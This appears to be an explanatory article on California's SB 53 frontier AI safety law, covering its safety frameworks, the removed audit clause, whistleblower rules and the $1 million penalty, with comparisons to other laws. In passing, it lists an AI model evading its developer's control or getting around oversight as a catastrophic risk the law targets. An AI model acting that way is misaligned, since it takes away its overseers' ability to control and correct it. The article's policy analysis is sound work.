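# Does California's SB 53 let AI companies grade their own homework?

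## What does SB 53 require, and what is the complaint against it?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write down how they guard against catastrophes, publish that document and follow it. The developers largely decide what goes into the document. Critics complain that this lets AI companies "grade their own homework" because they set their own standards, judge whether they have met them, and face little penalty if they haven't.

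### Which companies, and which risks

A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on its training compute and revenue. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25, a tenth as much. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer, and only this group has the heaviest duties.

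The duty to report on a new release applies only to frontier models, so a frontier developer can release a model trained with less computing without reporting on it. Legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks later. The state's Department of Technology must advise each year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions, but it can't change them itself. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General use regulations to redefine who is covered.

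Everything then turns on "catastrophic risk". In SB 53 this means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
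- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harm from information that is already public in similar form, lawful federal activity, and falls in share prices.

This scope is narrow. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to ten thousand people in separate conversations, SB 53 doesn't cover it, because there is no single incident and the conduct isn't on the list. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malware but directs the attack itself, the cyberattack clause probably doesn't apply, because the gang is providing human oversight. The July 2025 draft would have covered that case, since it included models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". But the final law is broader than the July draft in another way, because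 it lowered the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

### The duties, in order

SB 53 first requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could become catastrophically risky, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a lay summary from shortly after the signing, put that verb in quotation marks with good reason, because on a plain reading a developer could satisfy the requirement by honestly describing a minimal approach. The words "comply with" matter more,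 because they turn a company's published promises into legal obligations.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The text does not forbid a change that loosens the rules.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only list the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may include all of this in the "system card" that AI companies already tend to publish with a model.

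Some of the most useful information that SB 53 requires is kept from the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The risk summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

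SB 53 bars frontier developers from gagging or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or a responsible superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's main criticism of the late amendments, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), is that they narrowed who qualifies. The word "illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report violations of the law, including SB 53. But an engineer outside the safety team who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule is left unprotected. Contractors also lost their protection under SB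 53, including many of the outside testers whom companies hire to attack their models.

Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

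### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 grew out of a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of both, introduced in February 2024. The first version of SB 1047 would have required developers to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before releasing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The version that reached the governor still included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, a required shutdown capability, outside auditors, a new state board, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, rising to 30% for repeat offenders. These provisions are listed in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

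Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and he asked for rules with more evidence behind them. The first objection seems inconsistent with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His statement that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable" also seems inconsistent with SB 53.

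After the veto Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report with Cuéllar among its authors, spell out the idea. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and has them disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then get the power to verify what the companies claim. (Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, one of the companies in question.)

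The early text of SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's versions. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced on 9 July 2025 that he was expanding the bill on the working group's model. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030 in its July analysis of *SB 53* (2025). Amendments in early September then weakened the bill by removing the audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping the requirement to publish internal-use assessments online.

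The committee said the cuts addressed "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, similarly attributed them to industry lobbying. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

It is debatable whether the final law still deserves the name "trust but verify". Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that SB 53 carries out the principle "through disclosure requirements". On this view, making a promise public and legally binding lets others hold the company to it. Anthropic also argued that without a law, competition could push developers to scale back their voluntary safety practices. That seems right as far as it goes, but an outsider who reads a published framework can't see whether anyone inside the company is following it. The committee's staff also noted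 that the deleted audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

### The complaint

The "homework" phrase has no traceable author in this debate. Searches in several wordings turn up nobody who used it of SB 53, so no first use can be established. It is a convenient label for an argument that identifiable people made in other words. That argument contains four claims, which can be true or false independently of one another:

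1. Companies write the standard. The committee's staff, who were not campaigning against the bill, wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law*, made the same point as a criticism: developers must disclose their safety practices, but the law doesn't make them run safety tests.
2. Nobody outside has to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) finds "no systematic way to verify compliance" in the law, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise lists the missing audit mandate as a main gap and gives the law its "vague" rating on accountability.
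3. The law creates no liability for harm. Wiener advertised this himself. When he announced the July amendments on social media, he closed one message with the words "No liability", as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports. Winshell counted the liability provisions among the things that legislators traded away.
4. The penalty is small. It stops at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The committee's staff called this "much more lenient" than SB 1047.

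Only the claims about standards and checking are about whether companies grade their own homework. The claims about liability and penalties concern what happens after a company falls short, and a legislature could fix either pair of problems without fixing the other. Even within the first pair, an auditor who confirmed that a company had followed a weak framework exactly would answer the complaint about checking but not the one about standards.

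Critics also cite Governor Newsom, who signed the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough", and then, "I'm just being candid." The original context of the remark is unclear, so he may have had in mind audits, penalties, or the many AI harms that SB 53 was never meant to address. The remark shows that he thought the law was modest, but not that he agreed with any of the four claims.

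Other opponents thought that SB 53 already did too much. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported just before the final votes that AI companies opposed even this modest reporting bill as the first step down a slippery slope. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* names Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those who warned that any state AI laws would overburden the industry and who wanted Congress to block them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the committee that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty, and objected that a revenue threshold made the bill too lenient on small developers of dangerous models. The free-market Reason Foundation, though also wary of regulation, gave SB 53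 qualified approval in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The slippery-slope prediction has held up rather well. New York built on SB 53 with its own RAISE Act, and in 2026 Illinois passed the first state law to require third-party safety auditors, according to a lawmakers' statement on Capitol Releases. Whether that counts against SB 53 depends on whether one thinks it should have required auditors from the start.

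## Who checks whether a company's safety framework is good and is followed?

SB 53 leaves a large frontier developer almost free to decide what counts as safe, because the law specifies which topics its safety framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. A company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and the Attorney General can sue, but nobody outside the company is responsible for finding out whether it has done so.

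### Who sets the standard

The enacted text, archived by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches ten things:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its framework;
2. setting and testing the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
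5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

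Every item is about process. Nothing in the list limits how dangerous a model may be, names a test that a developer must run, or tells it when to hold a model back. The first item looks like an outside standard, but a developer only has to describe how it approaches such standards, and doesn't have to adopt any. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out a starker gap: a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a system already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. (It would have one if its own framework promised a response.)

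The group also argues that a big AI company could write, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, but this is probably too strong. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General can sue a company that fails to publish a "compliant document". A page saying that the company does nothing arguably isn't a framework. But a thin document with a modest protocol under each heading would very likely pass, which is enough to support the critics' point.

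The gap analysis from Stanford Law School reaches a similar verdict by scoring the law against ten principles of AI governance. It rates SB 53 "partial" on three, "vague" on five and "absent" on two. Some of the low ratings matter little here, since one of the "absent" principles concerns the origin and quality of training data, which SB 53 was never meant to regulate. The "vague" rating for safety is more relevant, and rests partly on the lack of any ban on releasing a dangerous model. But the analysis is wrong to describe SB 53 as merely providing "disclosure of intentions", because a company that discloses an intention in its framework then has to carry it out.

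Supporters left the standard out on purpose. In a letter to the legislature, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the choice at more length. They argue that AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in something ineffective, but waiting leaves society exposed, so the state should first make companies produce evidence. They don't regard SB 53 as final, and they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

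This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty of care. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. What counts as reasonable can change as the field develops, without a new vote. The drawback is that companies wouldn't know exactly what the duty meant until a court ruled on it.

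### Breaking one's own rules

SB 53 holds a developer mainly to the commitments in its own framework. If a developer skips a test it promised in its framework, it has violated the law. If it then publishes a statement that it followed the framework, it has probably violated the law again, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

A made-up case shows the weakness. Two developers, Alder and Birch, finish models with the same abilities. Alder's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test each new model for at least 30 days before release, to see whether it helps with biological weapons. Birch's promises external testing in proportion to the risk. Both give the same laboratory ten days, get the same reassuring results and release their models. The public bears the same risk from both, but only Alder has broken the law. It's hard to imagine what evidence could show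 that Birch had.

So the duty to comply gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks like Birch's. Companies also have reasons to be precise. Staff, customers and rivals read these documents, and the Attorney General might argue that a framework with no usable threshold isn't compliant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. A company that has already written a precise framework for the EU gains little by writing a vague one for California, beyond some reduction in legal exposure.

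According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, leading developers now keep two documents, a voluntary policy and a separate framework written for SB 53. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI made the same split in May 2026. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so it can make more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy at less risk.

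That split determines what SB 53 had to do with a much-criticized change at Anthropic. In February 2026 the company removed its commitments to pause its own development regardless of what its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, still describes Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed, but recommends that the company reverse changes made in version 3.0 of its scaling policy.

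The pause commitments were part of Anthropic's voluntary policy. Unless its SB 53 framework repeated them, the law required nothing of the company when it changed them, beyond the general ban on misleading statements about risk. If the framework had included them, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official would have had to approve the change or the justification. The law's wording even seems to let a company change its framework up to a month before telling the public.

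It isn't certain that SB 53 required a framework from Anthropic at the time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer as of 26 January 2026. Coverage depends on training compute, which SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish. Anthropic acted as if the law covered it, but an outsider could not have confirmed that it did.

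According to TensorFeed, a company "cannot quietly walk back" its statutory framework. That's about right, though the company can still walk it back openly.

### What outsiders can see

SB 53 gives the state no inspectors. The state relies instead on summaries of companies' internal risk assessments, incident reports, tips from employees, and what companies publish on their websites. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review reports from developers.

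These channels are limited. A developer must send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that hasn't committed to an assessment in its framework can skip it and send nothing. SB 53 gives the Office no express power to demand the full assessment or test the model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Office also has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a tip reveals a danger but no violation. Under this "trust but verify" approach, the state mostly reads what companies send and sues if something looks wrong.

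Outsiders would have seen more under the July 2025 draft, with the amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed:

| | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail in the framework | "Specific detail" on each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Whether outsiders could reproduce the risk assessments | Developer states how far they could | No requirement |
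| Use of outside evaluators | Developer discloses their time and access, their independence, and any limits on what they may reveal | Developer discloses the extent of their involvement |
| A model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds for the first time | Developer reports it to the Attorney General | No separate report |

The change on evaluators matters most to the complaint that companies grade their own homework. "An outside laboratory tested the model" could describe two months of testing with full access and freedom to publish, or a weekend under a strict confidentiality agreement. Readers would have learned which under the July wording. The enacted law allows a developer that used no outside evaluators to comply by disclosing that fact.

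SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But the company first decides what is necessary, and SB 53 does not require routine review of that decision. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the state would need a lawsuit or its general investigative powers to get them. Business groups objected to having to justify redactions at all.

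Critics can still use what companies disclose. In 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Both warnings were meaningful because the companies had defined thresholds beforehand. The committee's staff also noted that outside experts can test a released model against a published threshold and check whether they get the same result as the developer.

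Researchers can also compare the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored those of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, and argues that public scores can push companies to improve, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the field again in the summer of 2026 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, or a clear account of who makes decisions.

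This is mixed evidence for SB 53. Frameworks got longer, as supporters hoped, but some stayed vague exactly where precision would create legal risk. It's hard to tell how much the law contributed to either result, because companies were already publishing such documents before it passed and Europe was pressing them at the same time. Scores of this kind also measure only what a company wrote, so a developer could rank first and still ignore its framework completely.

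### Insiders who speak up

A company's own staff are best placed to notice that it is ignoring its framework, so it matters a good deal whether they can safely report it. SB 53 is stronger here than its reputation suggests. The Institute for Law & AI explains that because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reasonably believes this has happened and tells a government agency.

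Besides the narrowing of who qualifies for whistleblower protection, Winshell reports in the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments limited that protection, in most cases, to harm that has already happened. The claim seems to confuse what companies must report with what employees may report. Companies must report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Employees in safety roles may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and they need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

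An employee still has to judge whether a danger is large enough to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is difficult. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that backed an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". The Institute for Law & AI also expects the threshold to deter whistleblowers. It notes that nobody yet knows which jobs count as safety roles. A court could include everyone who works on information security, or only a handful of people on a safety team.

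Vague wording protects a company from reports by its staff as well as from enforcement by the state. An Alder employee who learns of the ten-day test can report a broken promise. Birch has broken no promise, so an employee there can report only if they work in a safety role and reasonably fear a catastrophe.

The clearest gap is that neither SB 53 nor the general statute protects contractors, including outside testers. The July draft would have barred companies from using contracts to keep outside evaluators from going to the Attorney General. Winshell found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors and cover any safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended a narrower scope, arguing that protecting more people would lead to more unfair use against companies and more risk to trade secrets. That argument is weaker because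 SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not leaks to the press.

If an employee covered by SB 53 shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Commentators disagree about whether an employee who suffers retaliation can recover damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available in addition to court orders. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* finds no compensatory or punitive damages in the law and predicts long, expensive litigation. SB 53's text mentions injunctions and attorney's fees and leaves other laws' remedies in place, so any damages would have to come from those other laws.

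### The audit that lawmakers removed

In July 2025, the legislative committee's staff compared developers that assess themselves to students who "grade their own exams" and concluded that SB 53 needed outside verification.

Under the proposed clause, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 1 January 2030. The auditor would have had access to all materials reasonably needed, and the audit team would have included experts in corporate compliance and in the safety of AI models. The auditor would have reported any substantial failure to follow the company's framework, and every place where the framework was too unclear to tell whether the company had followed it. The Attorney General would have received a high-level summary within 30 days, and the full report would have stayed with the company.

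The instruction to list unclear passages was the cleverest part because it directly addressed Birch. A vague promise would have remained legal, but the Attorney General would have heard about it every year. The auditor would not have judged whether a clear framework was good enough, so the company would still have set its own standard.

Lawmakers dropped the clause in early September, and the committee's later analysis cites only opponents' concerns as the reason. One reasonable argument against the clause was that AI auditing was immature, with no agreed standards for evaluations and too little access to companies' systems, as people had warned during the working group's public consultation. A mandatory audit by people who don't know what to look for can do harm, because the company can then point to a certificate that means little.

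But the immaturity of auditing in 2025 was a reason to delay audits, and the clause already delayed them by more than four years. That immaturity doesn't explain why there should be no audits in 2030. The staff also expected the mandate itself to create a market for auditors.

The more serious worry is that, under the clause, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The draft prohibited auditors from knowingly misstating or omitting material facts, but the maximum penalty for an auditor was $10,000, which is small compared with the fees a large AI company could offer. Having the state choose auditors or making the penalties much heavier would help. Even a lenient auditor, though, would have had to sign any false report. Without audits, Americans for Responsible Innovation expect enforcement only in "fairly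 egregious cases", which seems a reasonable prediction because the law relies on someone happening to notice a violation.

### New audit laws in California and elsewhere

California passed two more laws on the subject in 2026, neither of which restores the deleted clause. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent organizations to verify claims about AI safety. Its sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, said legislators backed it "overwhelmingly", in Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Developers can ask a designated organization for a check but don't have to, and those that expect to pass are presumably the most likely to ask.

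AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors from 2029. It regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. The two laws weaken the argument that AI auditing is too immature, since they could give California designated verifiers and registered auditors before 2030, when the deleted audit requirement would have taken effect. But California still has no law requiring frontier developers to use them. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports on a December proposal to create that requirement.

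States that regulate frontier AI differ on whether to require independent audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups California, New York and Illinois together as states that have enacted oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In July 2025, California committee staff described New York's RAISE Act as requiring independent audits, and called this arguably its most significant difference from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul later proposed replacing the whole bill with language close to California's, and the sponsors won back only part of what they had wanted. The law she signed apparently does not require audits, since Illinois lawmakers described their 2026 law as the first in any state to require third-party safety auditors.

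Illinois is therefore where to look for evidence on whether compulsory audits work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. There is much less agreement about who should check them. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

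## Would a $1 million penalty and no new liability deter a large AI company?

A $1 million penalty is probably enough to make a large AI company publish its documents on time. On its own, it's too small to stop a company from breaking a safety promise that would cost tens of millions of dollars to keep. SB 53 therefore depends heavily on the other risks a company faces, such as losing customers, investors or later lawsuits.

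### What the penalty clause covers

Under the enacted text archived by AGORA, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty for any of four failures:

- not publishing a document that SB 53 requires, not sending it to the state, or producing one that doesn't comply;
- making a false or misleading statement of the kind the law bans;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not complying with its own framework.

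The penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A court could order far less than that for a report that was a week late. Five violations could cost a company up to $5 million in total.

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. Alder, the made-up developer, promised 30 days of outside testing and allowed only ten. A court could find one violation, for the broken promise, or two if Alder also published a statement that it had followed its framework. The Attorney General might argue for 20, one for each missing day, but that argument seems weak because the clause doesn't provide for daily penalties.

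Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, not a city attorney, a competitor or a person injured by a model. The low ceiling may also make the Attorney General less likely to sue, since a case against a company with excellent lawyers could easily cost more than $1 million. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't let the office recover its legal costs or direct penalties into a state law enforcement fund. SB 1047 dealt with this problem by doing both, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

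The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under this clause. The clause also doesn't mention injunctions, so the Attorney General would need some other law to ask a court to stop a release.

### How the ceiling changed

The bill's text of 8 July 2025 left the penalty amounts blank, with a separate blank for willful or reckless violations. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed scaling penalties to what the company knew and how much danger it created. In September, lawmakers replaced that scale with a single maximum penalty.

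| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, or nothing if the company fixed a first violation within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

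The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized this in September as a cut from $10 million to $1 million. That's accurate for the overall maximum, but the $10 million figure applied only to repeated violations of the worst kind. For an innocent mistake, the maximum penalty rose a hundredfold, and the 30-day chance to fix it disappeared. If Alder knowingly cut its testing short but created no material risk, it would have faced at most $100,000 under the July draft.

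Business groups had a point when they objected that the law allows a $1 million fine for a "paperwork error", though a judge who imposed the full amount for a harmless error would be ignoring the instruction to consider severity. Losing the higher penalty for repeat offenders mattered more. A company that pays $1 million, decides the violation was worth it and does it again now faces the same maximum.

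### When is a violation worth the fine?

A purely self-interested company would obey the law when

p × n × F + C > G

Here p is the chance that the state catches and penalizes a violation, n is the number of violations, F is the fine per violation, C is the expected cost of the other consequences (lost customers, nervous investors, legal fees, later lawsuits), and G is what the company gains by breaking the law.

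The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the law's $500 million revenue threshold. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 53 minutes. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, or $1 million every 90 seconds.

These comparisons show that the fine wouldn't hurt much, but whether it deters a violation depends on G, the company's gain from that violation. Even a trivial fine can deter a violation that gains the company nothing.

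Suppose Alder has $10 billion in yearly revenue, and its new model will bring in another $1 billion a year, half of it profit. By cutting 20 days from the promised testing, Alder starts earning that profit 20 days sooner, which is worth about $27 million. If nothing but the fine matters, the result depends on how many violations a court finds:

| Violations | Maximum total penalty | Time to earn it at $10 billion a year | Time to earn it at $350 billion a year | Chance of punishment needed to outweigh a $27 million gain |
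|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 53 minutes | 90 seconds | Certainty isn't enough |
| 10 | $10 million | 9 hours | 15 minutes | Certainty isn't enough |
| 100 | $100 million | 3.7 days | 2.5 hours | 27% |

Alder comes out ahead with one violation, or even ten, even if it is certain to be caught. A hundred violations could change the answer, but it's hard to see how one shortened test would produce that many unless a court counted users or conversations. At a 10% chance of punishment, a hundred violations would carry an expected penalty of $10 million, so the other costs would still have to exceed $17 million to deter Alder.

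The $27 million figure is invented and could be too high or too low. An early launch might just bring forward sales that Alder would have made anyway, which would reduce the gain. If a rival is about to release a similar model, launching 20 days earlier could be worth much more. But even if punishment were certain, a single $1 million fine would outweigh the gain only if the model earned less than about $18 million a year in profit.

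The penalty is more likely to deter a company from skipping a transparency report. Writing up tests it has already run costs little, and it gains little by not publishing unless the results are embarrassing. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine, or $100,000 on average, could well be enough to make it publish. The penalty therefore works less well as a duty gets more expensive to meet, and it is weakest when keeping a promise would delay a valuable release.

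### How other laws compare

New York and Illinois have since adopted California's maximum penalty for a first violation but set a higher one for repeat violations. New York's current wording, in the State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), takes effect in January 2027. The state had originally set maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment brought them closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Illinois penalties also include $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct certain disclosure statements.

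Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations involving general-purpose AI models.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 (framework duties from 2028) | $1 million | $3 million |
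| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of training compute | 30% of that cost |

For a company with Alder's $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million. A 9% chance of paying it would outweigh the $27 million gain. New York's higher penalty for later violations makes much less difference. If every violation after the first counts as a later one, ten violations could cost $28 million there, compared with $10 million in California. From 2028, though, a company that breaks a single promise in its framework could face a first penalty of up to $1 million in each of the three states.

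SB 1047's penalties were larger than SB 53's but harder to trigger. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For a $1 billion training run, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. An earlier version based penalties on the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labor, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

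But SB 1047's percentage penalty would have applied only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It wouldn't have applied to Alder's shortened test if the test did no harm and created no imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state punish that broken promise before anyone is hurt. This is an advantage in a law meant to prevent catastrophes, and critics who compare only the size of the penalties tend to miss it.

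### Can victims sue?

Senator Wiener's "No liability" message means that SB 53 creates no new claim for people harmed by an AI model. It doesn't mean that AI companies are immune from lawsuits. According to a clause in AGORA's copy, the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so someone who could have sued an AI company for negligence before 2026 still can.

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code generally makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cites it as existing law that SB 1047 would have added to. A victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. Victims may also be able to bring claims over defective products, though it's less settled whether an AI model counts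 as a product.

New York's and Illinois's laws say expressly that they create no private right to sue. SB 53 has no such statement, as Wilson Sonsini points out, although it does let employees sue over retaliation. A victim's lawyer might argue that this omission leaves room for other private suits. That argument would probably fail, because California courts generally look for clear signs that legislators meant to create a private right, and SB 53's penalty clause suggests they didn't, since it leaves penalties to the Attorney General. Some plaintiffs could more plausibly sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but that law doesn't provide ordinary damages for injuries.

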